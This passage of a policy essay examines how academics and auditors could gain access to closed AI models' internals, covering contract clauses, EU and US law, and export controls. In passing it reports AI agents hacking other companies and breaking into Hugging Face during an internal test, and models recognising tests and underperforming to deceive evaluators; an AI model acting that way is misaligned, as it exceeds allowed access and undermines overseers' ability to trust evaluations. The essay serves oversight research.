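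The critics are right that OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier, since employees don't usually need approval to talk to most of their colleagues. OpenAI's reply gives some reason to expect improvement, but the lack of industry standards doesn't explain why it fell short of the promise. Ahmad's statement may also be true, because an assessor can have very sensitive material and still be unable to ask the right person about it.

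For interpretability, what visiting researchers can do with the model matters more than whether they have access to Slack. "Employee-like" access might not include reading activations, since many of a developer's employees have no need to do so. A better benchmark is the access given to the developer's own interpretability team, who do the same work. The published terms of Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI do not yet make clear whether Goodfire has that level of access.

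### Would it work for a university?

On-site work suits exploratory interpretability better than a restricted interface does. Researchers often don't know which layer matters until they have looked at several, and they need to inspect odd cases by eye. In the lie-detection study described earlier, a researcher on site could immediately spot a mistake in how the code averaged activations, without requesting another set of scores.

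A six-day visit is too short to train and check interpretability tools on an unfamiliar model. Six weeks might be enough for a group that arrives with code already tested on an open model. Apollo's four months would suit a substantial study, but a team of six working for four months does two years of one person's work, which few university laboratories could spare.

Anthropic and OpenAI have named no universities as embedded evaluators. The participants include specialist evaluators with far more money than a typical university laboratory, such as METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models, own no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. Most academics could easily meet the equity condition, but a laboratory that relies on a developer's grants might not meet the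 condition of financial independence.

METR's March visit needed only one person for three weeks, which a university could manage. Anthropic had also trusted a single outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, with access earlier. An academic could join a visiting evaluator's team, but the evaluator's agreement would determine what they could study. A student could instead intern at the developer, but would then be working for the company whose model they were studying.

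For most academics, two visits to a reading room would be a more realistic request than an embedded post. A researcher whose pilot already worked on an open model could spend three weeks choosing layers and training probes on the closed one, then take home the approved scores and write the paper. The researcher could later return for a week to run the controls that reviewers asked for. Between visits, the developer would need to keep the same model version, the researcher's code and the saved activations.

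The developer could also let a second group repeat the study in the same room. That group could check the activations as well as the published scores, and it would cost the developer less than the first because the software would already work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

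## Contract terms that decide whether findings are independent

Even with excellent access, findings can be untrustworthy if the developer chose the researchers, wrote their question and kept the right to stop their paper. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that companies have promised evaluators access. The contract affects which evidence researchers collect and how much of it readers see.

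Suppose half of all studies of closed models find a serious fault, and developers approve every favourable paper but only one in five unfavourable ones. Out of 100 studies, 50 favourable papers and 10 unfavourable ones would be published, so only 17% of published papers would report a fault. Even if every paper were accurate, the literature would greatly understate how often studies find serious faults.

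Readers can correct for this only if they know the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant deep access through custom contracts that the public rarely sees. The terms of OpenAI's November 2026 pilots are more public because Transluce and Apollo Research have published many of them. The table gives a weak and a strong version of each important clause.

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version | What a reader can look for |
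|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer picks the researchers | An outside panel picks them, and the developer can object only on listed grounds | Who chose the team, and how many people the developer rejected |
| Payment | The developer pays and decides on renewal | An independent funder pays, and the developer supplies a fixed amount of computing | A funding statement that includes credits, equipment and earlier contracts |
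| Question | The developer writes it | The researchers write it and can revise it | A dated plan from before the study, with later changes marked |
| Further access | The developer can refuse without giving reasons | The contract lists the permitted operations, and refusals need written reasons | A list of requests and answers |
| Publication | The developer must approve the paper | The researchers can publish after a fixed review period, whatever they found | Who had the final say, and when the developer received the draft |
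| Redaction | The developer can remove anything it calls confidential | It can remove only listed kinds of detail, and a neutral person checks | Marked gaps, with the reason for each |
| Disputes | The developer decides | An outside arbiter decides by a deadline | The arbiter's name and the number of disputes |
| Later jobs | No rule | Researchers disclose job talks and wait before joining the developer they studied | A statement about recent offers and applications |

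### Who chooses the people and pays them

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part in the pilot, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for excluding someone, but OpenAI's choice of organisations probably matters more to independence, because a developer that wanted an easy review could invite a lenient evaluator and approve all its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. For academic research, a developer could accept proposals through an open call and let an outside panel rank them.

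Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. These terms are stricter than OpenAI's usual practice. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or in credits for using its models, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

That promise protects the fee for one study, but an evaluator may worry about the next contract. If a group earns a third of its income from one developer, it has a reason to be lenient even when every fee is guaranteed. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, and calls for urgent work on payment models that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

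Free computing time can also give a developer influence over a study, because the study has to stop if the time runs out. The contract should fix the amount in advance and include enough for the control experiments.

### Who sets the question

OpenAI's September principles centre on "safety claims", which Constantin describes as specific assertions about a model's safety that can be tested with evidence. Each claim should state its assumptions and limits. Apollo Research takes the same approach in its own principles, which it calls a minimal starting point.

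A written claim gives an auditor something definite to try to disprove, but whoever writes it can make it narrow enough to pass the audit. "Training did not reward deception" is a much stronger claim if it covers every training run than if it covers one stage of one run, and a hurried reader may not notice which one the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's.

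Scope has already caused trouble in Apollo's pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI could provide everything it promised and still give Apollo material about only a small part of the training.

Academics should write their own question and register a dated plan before they see the model, so that readers can see which results the researchers predicted and which they found later. They also need permission to change the plan, because interpretability studies often turn up something more interesting than what the researcher was looking for.

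### Refusals that the researcher can report

Transluce will publish what further access it asked for during its pilot, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its conditions and limitations publicly. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

Meinke's complaint suggests this right is worth having. Readers learned of the problem within three weeks of the pilot's announcement, long before any report could appear. Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. According to EconoTimes, researchers at Nightingale think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. If that happens, readers will know that an inconclusive report may reflect missing access and doesn't mean the model is safe.

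A right to complain about refused access doesn't oblige the developer to grant it. A list of refusals can also make the developer look more open than it is, because researchers may not request what they expect it to refuse. The list should therefore cover everything the developer struck out during negotiations, starting from the first proposal. If a university asked for activations at ten layers and got them at only one, its paper should say so.

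### Approval, delay and unreleased models

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 are an example of weak publication terms. An assessor could publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it in writing. OpenAI's confidential information included the assessor's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement, so an assessor would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the paper.

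OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it let METR, Apollo and others publish their work. It may therefore have been less restrictive in practice than the wording of its contracts suggests. But readers of a favourable report could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked an unfavourable one.

Transluce's 2026 terms are clearly better. Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI gets an advance copy and can request redactions. Transluce can also describe the agreement, and has done so.

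It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If the most serious fault appears only in that model, the public report will not include it. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI would still learn about the fault.

The 2025 excerpts define a model as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the proposed publication date, so researchers can seek to publish once the model is out. That doesn't help if OpenAI never releases the model. A stronger clause would allow publication when the model is released or after 12 months, whichever comes first.

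**Time to fix a fault.** OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish, but the reasonable amount of time depends on the type of fault. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats a fault as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. Most problems with a model's behaviour don't meet all three conditions, so Transluce classes them as behavioural flaws.

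A string of text that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any topic would usually pass the test, so the developer should hear about it first. A probe result showing that a model often recognises when it is being tested probably wouldn't, because it gives attackers little help and nobody knows of a specific fix. The developer should have time to check such a result for errors, but has no good reason to delay the paper until it solves the problem.

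### What the developer may black out

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess those conclusions.

This protects the conclusion more than the evidence. Apollo might be able to publish "we found signs that training rewarded deception" but not the training examples that showed it. Readers would then have to trust Apollo, much as they had to trust METR when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

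Some findings are too dangerous to publish. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends generally publishing high-level findings, except for results that confirm a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness. This exception makes publication depend partly on the result, which complicates a rule against hiding bad news, because a developer could describe many unfavourable findings as exploitable weaknesses. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide when the exception applies.

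The parties can settle most of this before an interpretability study starts. They could agree that the developer may remove layer numbers, vector sizes and exact attack strings, but not accuracy figures, failed experiments or the comparison with a control. One of the 2025 excerpts ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. A developer could easily argue that a probe's weights are a trade secret, so the contract should name the probe among the things that researchers can publish.

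### What employees tell visitors

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be wrong or may be describing another team's work. But it also gives OpenAI control over what its staff can reveal about the company, except where Apollo finds other evidence.

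OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October made these conversations look riskier. The three regarded working with outside safety groups as part of their jobs, and they say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the company disputes this. Both that article and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) report OpenAI's explanation that the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

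Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to outsiders can still share something that the rules prohibit, and an employer can enforce a rule more strictly against someone who has annoyed it. An access agreement can make such disputes less likely by naming the employees who may help and listing what they may share. The agreement should also bar the developer from disciplining anyone for honest answers within those limits. Otherwise, the people who know most about the model may stay silent, even if the visitors are free to describe their own restrictions.

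### Disputes and later jobs

Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI first. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. The committee, which Transluce describes as independent, is part of the organisation under assessment, so an arbiter appointed by both parties would be stronger.

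Deadlines for resolving disputes may matter as much as the choice of arbiter. If a dispute over access takes three weeks to resolve during a six-week pilot, the evaluator loses half the pilot even if they win. The contract should require access disputes to be resolved within a few working days, and extend the study by however long each one takes.

A ban on researchers joining the developer helps readers more than a ban on joining a competitor, which protects the developer's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods both for people moving from an auditor to a company and for people moving from a company to an auditor. Apollo Research has a related internal rule that excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of it.

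A doctoral student who studies how a model represents grammar doesn't need the same restrictions as an auditor, because few results of that kind could embarrass the developer. It should be enough for such researchers to disclose in the paper any discussions about a job with the developer. Only researchers who judge the developer's safety should have to wait before taking a job there.

### Standards for comparing agreements

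Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard also places duties on evaluators, such as publishing and following a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find (Requirement 5.4). If other evaluators document their conditions the same way, readers can compare agreements without reading the contracts.

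*Frontier AI Auditing* rates the audit itself, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence its conclusions deserve:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
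- AAL-3 takes fewer assumptions for granted, but isn't yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Transluce's pilot seems closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. Transluce sees raw chains of thought and internal evaluations, but OpenAI selects the evaluations and decides on any further access. The follow-up planned for 2027 could change that.

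Readers need to know an audit's publication terms as well as its level, because an auditor could have AAL-2 access and write a thorough report for the board, while redactions leave outsiders with little more than the report's verdict. The paper's contributors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, who negotiate these agreements and would benefit from stronger terms, but are also well placed to know from experience which terms cause problems.

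### Meta's 2020 election studies

Academics have already tried a large collaboration with a company that controlled the data. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to study the political effects of Facebook and Instagram with a team of outside academics. On paper, the terms gave the academics strong protection for their independence. Meta did not pay them, the researchers registered their analyses in advance, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers. Meta could check drafts for privacy and legal problems but could not block a paper because of its findings.

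Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model for future collaborations. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed it. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew much more about what data existed, so the academics could not easily request data they didn't know about.

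A company's actions can affect a study's results even when academics control the text of their papers. One experiment compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had used emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment. The ranked feed in the study therefore differed from the one people saw at other times, and readers could come away with too favourable a view of the algorithm.

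Interpretability researchers could run into the same trouble if a developer changed a filter or updated the model halfway through a study. The contract should require the developer to keep a dated log of every change that could affect the results, and to let the researchers publish it. The contract should also require a catalogue of available checkpoints and datasets, with short descriptions, so that the researchers know what they can request.

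### What a university needs from the contract

Auditors can sometimes do useful work without publishing, because a board or regulator may act on a confidential report, but academics usually can't. Universities commonly let a sponsor delay a paper for a month or two, but many refuse contracts that let the sponsor veto one. A doctoral student also has to show the work to a supervisor and examiners, and the thesis normally goes into a library. Under the 2025 excerpts, the student's results would have been OpenAI's confidential information.

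Repeated reviews can delay a student's thesis more than a single long one. If the developer has 30 days to review each version, a conference paper, its revision and a thesis chapter could spend a total of 90 days in review. Allowing only seven days for each version after the first would reduce the maximum to 44. The contract should also treat the developer's silence as consent, because otherwise a busy lawyer can block a paper by not replying.

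A university laboratory may have members from ten countries, and the developer may want to approve each member. Transluce's published grounds for screening do not include nationality, although the law sometimes restricts what foreign nationals may see. The contract should state the grounds for rejection and set a date for the decision, so that no student spends a year preparing for a study they can't join. Someone who can't see the activations may still be able to work with the approved probe scores.

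**Replication by rivals.** Competitors, such as another university group or an interpretability company, are often the most motivated to find a mistake. An agreement that limits the results to non-commercial use, as OpenAI's 2025 excerpts did, could prevent a company from building on them. Conflict-of-interest rules may also keep a rival developer's researchers off the site. The original team should at least be allowed to publish its code, prompts and a version of the experiment that runs on an open-weight model. If the developer lets a second group in to repeat the study, the first group should not choose who it is.

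### Protection for good-faith research

An access agreement protects only the people who sign it. Someone who tries to confirm a published finding through an ordinary account may break the developer's terms of use, for example by attempting to bypass the model's safeguards. The developer could then close the account or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its vulnerability disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that the developer doesn't choose alone who evaluates its models.

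*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass reports to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. The last proposal could conflict with an access agreement, because a researcher who finds a general weakness in one closed model may have promised not to discuss it with the developer's competitors. The agreement should let the researcher warn those competitors after a short, fixed period, without revealing how the closed model works.

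*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends safe harbours, but would limit them to people who follow established best practices, and warns against leaving a gap in liability. The limit is fair because a promise that protected anyone who claimed to be a researcher would also protect attackers. But it could exclude inexperienced students, so a university should offer to supervise them and take responsibility for their conduct.

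Researchers who have signed an agreement need similar protection for honest mistakes. A student who accidentally saves activations from an unapproved layer should have to report it and delete the file, but shouldn't face a lawsuit. The contract can reserve heavy penalties for deliberate copying and spare researchers who promptly report accidents. Otherwise, researchers will have a good reason to hide mistakes that the developer's security staff need to know about.

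## What laws require and what governments restrict

As of early December 2026, none of the laws below entitles an academic to read a closed model's activations, although a law can compel access that a developer would not agree to by contract. The European Union's regulator has the strongest power to demand access, for itself and the experts it appoints. US state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit.

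| Law or code | What the government gets | What an outside auditor gets | What an academic gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Internals, including weights, on demand | Access only as the regulator's appointed expert | Access only as the regulator's appointed expert |
| EU Code of Practice | Reports on risks and on evaluators' access | Internals "as appropriate", if the developer signed | Outputs and chains of thought, if chosen as an evaluator |
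| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Data from large platforms | Nothing specific | Data from large platforms |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and risk summaries | No right of access | No right of access |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports | No right of access | No right of access |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Not covered here | A yearly audit of compliance | No right of access |

### The European Commission's power to open a model

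The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*).

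Article 92 mentions programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means", but not activations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific and lets the Commission request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. Reading activations inspects that state and steering modifies it, so the wording seems to cover both. With the weights, the Commission could also compute gradients and fine-tune a copy.

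Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request as much access to a model as the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which would stop the company from learning an auditor's test prompts. The request must suit the purpose of the evaluation and set a deadline. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of global annual turnover, which is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

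Academics can take part as the Commission's independent experts. The Commission may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. It must consider whether a candidate shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the candidate has had a contract with one over at least the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate, but the Commission will probably ask a laboratory about a study it has just finished at OpenAI.

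An expert appointed under Article 92 works on the Commission's question and is bound by professional secrecy. A professor who trained a probe in this role might learn a lot about the model, but would probably need the Commission's agreement to publish anything. Article 92 therefore allows official evaluations but is a poor substitute for research access.

**Enforcement so far.** The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the more detailed regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The power to request information is separate from the power to request access to a model, and no Article 92 request for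 access appears to be public.

The European Commission may not use the power often. It calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves formal powers for cases where these fall short. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that size could run a few deep evaluations but could hardly examine the internals of every new frontier model.

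An early test of the EU's AI Act concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked other companies. Euronews first reported in October that the AI Office was investigating, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

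The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that Article 92 doesn't apply to a model it has only used internally. This possible gap would matter a lot, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

### Whose access Appendix 3.4 covers

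The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements but can do so in other ways.

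Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the provision that names activations, gradients and logits. It requires that teams evaluating a model get "adequate access", including to these internals "as appropriate". People disagree about which teams this covers. Apollo Research describes it as a rule for in-house evaluators and wants EU guidance on what access outsiders should get. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), reads it together with a second appendix and concludes that independent external evaluators should get such access too.

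The text supports a position between these readings. Another part of the Code refers to "internal model evaluation teams (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)", which fits Apollo's reading. But Appendix 3.5 requires developers to give independent external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources "pursuant to Appendix 3.4", so the standard applies to outsiders too. Neither group has an unconditional right to activations.

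How much access the Code requires depends largely on the word "appropriate". The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An evaluator can work out from this what to prove, but not which layers or operations to expect access to. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice, and proposed their three access levels to fill the gap.

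The best argument for access to model internals under this definition is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, and the glossary's examples of deception include a model that detects a test and underperforms. Since models can recognise tests without saying so, an evaluator can reasonably argue that access to activations is necessary.

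The Code also helps the AI Office spot unequal treatment of internal and outside teams. Developers must describe the access and resources they gave to each, or have the outsiders report this directly. The AI Office could then ask, for example, why a company's own team used activations while outsiders got only text.

The Code lets a developer skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. An academic with a relevant doctorate and good security could qualify as an evaluator, but a study of grammar would not count as an assessment of systemic risk.

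**Access after release.** A separate provision, Measure 3.5, offers academics better terms but shallower access. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, a version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought where available. They must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. The measure doesn't list activations among the things developers must provide.

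Its publication rule is much stronger than OpenAI's 2025 contract terms. A developer normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the disclosure procedure and other conditions, or train its models on their tests without permission. A university negotiating access to activations could ask for the same protections, since most frontier developers have already accepted them for testing outputs.

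The AI Office may soon make the access rules more precise. In October it published a report on a workshop about scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators should have and gives internal-only models, training data and monitoring systems as examples. Activations are not among the examples, but an interpretability group could propose adding them.

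### Could the Digital Services Act be a model?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law of 2022 on online services, already gives academics access to data that companies would rather keep private. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure works like this:

1. A researcher asks a national regulator for "vetted" status and describes the data they need.
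2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the funding, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. The data must also be necessary for studying systemic risks in the EU or how well the platform reduces them.
3. The regulator in the country where the platform is based sends it a formal request.
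4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it has to suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator decides.

This would fix several faults in today's arrangements for closed models. The company doesn't choose the researcher, must give a recognised reason for objecting, and can't refuse without offering an alternative.

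If the university in the lie-detection study from earlier sections requested data under Article 40, the developer could reply that it has none, because developers don't normally save activations. To support the study, the law would have to require developers to run the model on the researcher's transcripts and, for steering, to let the researcher change the computation.

The objection about confidential information would also come up in almost every case, because activations can reveal the product's design, whereas platform data mainly raises questions of users' privacy. A regulator would need technical staff who could distinguish a request for one layer's averaged activations from a request that might expose a weight matrix.

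Some studies would fall outside the law. A project on how models represent truth might have no obvious link to systemic risk in Europe, and an interpretability company would probably fail the test of commercial independence. The user threshold would also exclude a very capable model with few customers, so a version of the law for AI should use the AI Act's list of models instead.

The Digital Services Act also shows how long such a right can take to become usable. It entered into force in November 2022, but the detailed rules for vetted researchers did not apply until 29 October 2025, almost three years later.

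### What American laws ask of auditors

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor. The law mentions model weights only as something to protect from theft and tampering, and it doesn't give outsiders a right to examine them.

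The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Academics therefore can't rely on these reports even to learn which failures are worth studying.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, close to California's law. Developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect in 2027 and doesn't provide for outside audits or access to activations.

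Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance", according to the passages that Charnock and colleagues quote. The audit clause doesn't name any form of access to the model, so an auditor could perhaps check compliance from documents and interviews, as financial auditors often do.

A developer's promises could extend that audit to the model's internals. If its framework commits staff to using activation probes to check for deception before release, the auditor has to check whether they did so properly. Records of the probes' results might be enough, but an auditor who doubted the records would have good grounds to ask for a rerun. If the framework covers only tests of outputs, the auditor may have nothing about internals to check.

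**Federal proposals.** US law lets federal inspectors into nuclear plants, banks and meat factories, as Charnock and colleagues note, but it has no equivalent for frontier AI developers. Goyal and colleagues mention federal proposals that would require audits. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill introduced in July 2026, will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

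Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would require Anthropic's competitors to do something like what Anthropic has voluntarily pledged. That would help auditors, but academics would benefit only if the law also let people study questions that the evaluators hadn't been hired to answer.

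The government could also require better access for evaluators through its standards for buying AI for high-stakes uses, as Apollo Research suggests. This might be quicker than a general law, but it would affect only developers that want government contracts.

### Public programmes that could pay for access

The US National Science Foundation is the most obvious broker for academics. It already funds NDIF, the shared service for experiments on open-weight models, and since 2024 it has led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the pilot, but they offered only ordinary API access to their models.

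SB 53 also created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. The cluster would help academics run large open-weight models, but it couldn't run a closed one unless its developer provided the weights.

A public programme could do more by paying for the software and legal work behind a shared service that gives many universities access to closed models. It could make its grant conditional on an open call for proposals and an outside panel. No public programme is known to have arranged such access yet.

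### When a government shuts researchers out

The US government can quickly cut off even black-box access. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security and a suspected way around the model's safeguards.

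Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers, so even an American student would have lost the model. The blanket suspension evidently didn't last, since Anthropic now offers a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. But a researcher four weeks into a study could have been unable to finish it.

An executive order ten days earlier had set up a voluntary scheme in which the US government sees certain models before any other outside partner. The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified, so a university can't predict whether the scheme will cover a particular model. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold with the EU's powers, whose legal basis is public.

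Ordinary export controls can also affect a laboratory that never sends anything abroad. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents are generally exempt, and so are the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. The research exemption generally doesn't cover secret material a company shares under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing a paper about a probe is therefore likely to raise fewer export-control problems than sharing the activations used to train it.

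The rules for closed models have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Unlike that rule, the June 2026 directive restricted use of the models as well as possession of the weights.

Universities should ask an export-control specialist about each team member before the study starts. The contract should also set out what happens if a government order interrupts the work. At a minimum, the developer could promise to preserve the model version and saved results, then extend the study by the length of the interruption. Moving the computation into an enclave may not solve the legal problem.

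### What the government institutes can see

The British and American institutes rely on agreements with developers, not on a power like Article 92. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement also covered joint safety research but didn't mention activations, gradients or weights.

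The UK AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models from several developers. Its partnership with Google DeepMind, which the company announced in December 2025, is closer to a research agreement because it includes sharing proprietary models and data, and joint work on monitoring models' reasoning. This could involve access to model internals, but the public description includes no commitment to provide it.

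Both institutes may have deeper access than they can disclose. UK AISI argues that state evaluators have special expertise in national security risks, and a developer may be willing to show them things it wouldn't show a university. Such access is of little use to academics unless the institute can bring them in as partners and let them publish. A secondment to an institute might be a realistic route for an individual researcher, provided they settle the publication terms before they start.

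The institutes can also get access more easily because they aren't regulators. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. An institute that can't issue fines is less threatening to developers, but it also can't compel them if they refuse.

### What a law for academics would have to specify

A right to "appropriate access for researchers" would leave universities in much the same position as evaluators under the Code of Practice. A useful law would have to settle at least these points:

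- **Models:** which developers and versions it covers, whether it includes models used only internally, and how long a developer must keep a version after withdrawing it.
- **Operations:** reading activations, changing them, computing gradients and fine-tuning, each listed separately, with a duty to run the model on the researcher's inputs.
- **Purpose:** whether basic science qualifies or only research on specified risks.
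- **People:** whether independent researchers and interpretability companies can apply, and how the law treats foreign nationals.
- **Decisions:** a public body with technical staff, a deadline, and a short list of reasons for refusal that the developer has to support with evidence.
- **Security:** where the computation runs, what may leave, and who tracks the total that all projects have extracted.
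- **Publication:** a fixed review period, limits on redaction, and a right for a second group to repeat the study.
- **Costs and penalties:** who pays for staff and computing, and what happens if a developer delays until the researcher's grant runs out.

Lawmakers could limit the burden on developers by setting a yearly quota of studies. By the earlier estimate, ten studies a year would take a developer about 550 staff hours including setup, or roughly a third of one full-time job. Applying a quota to every frontier developer would also remove the disadvantage of being the first to offer access.

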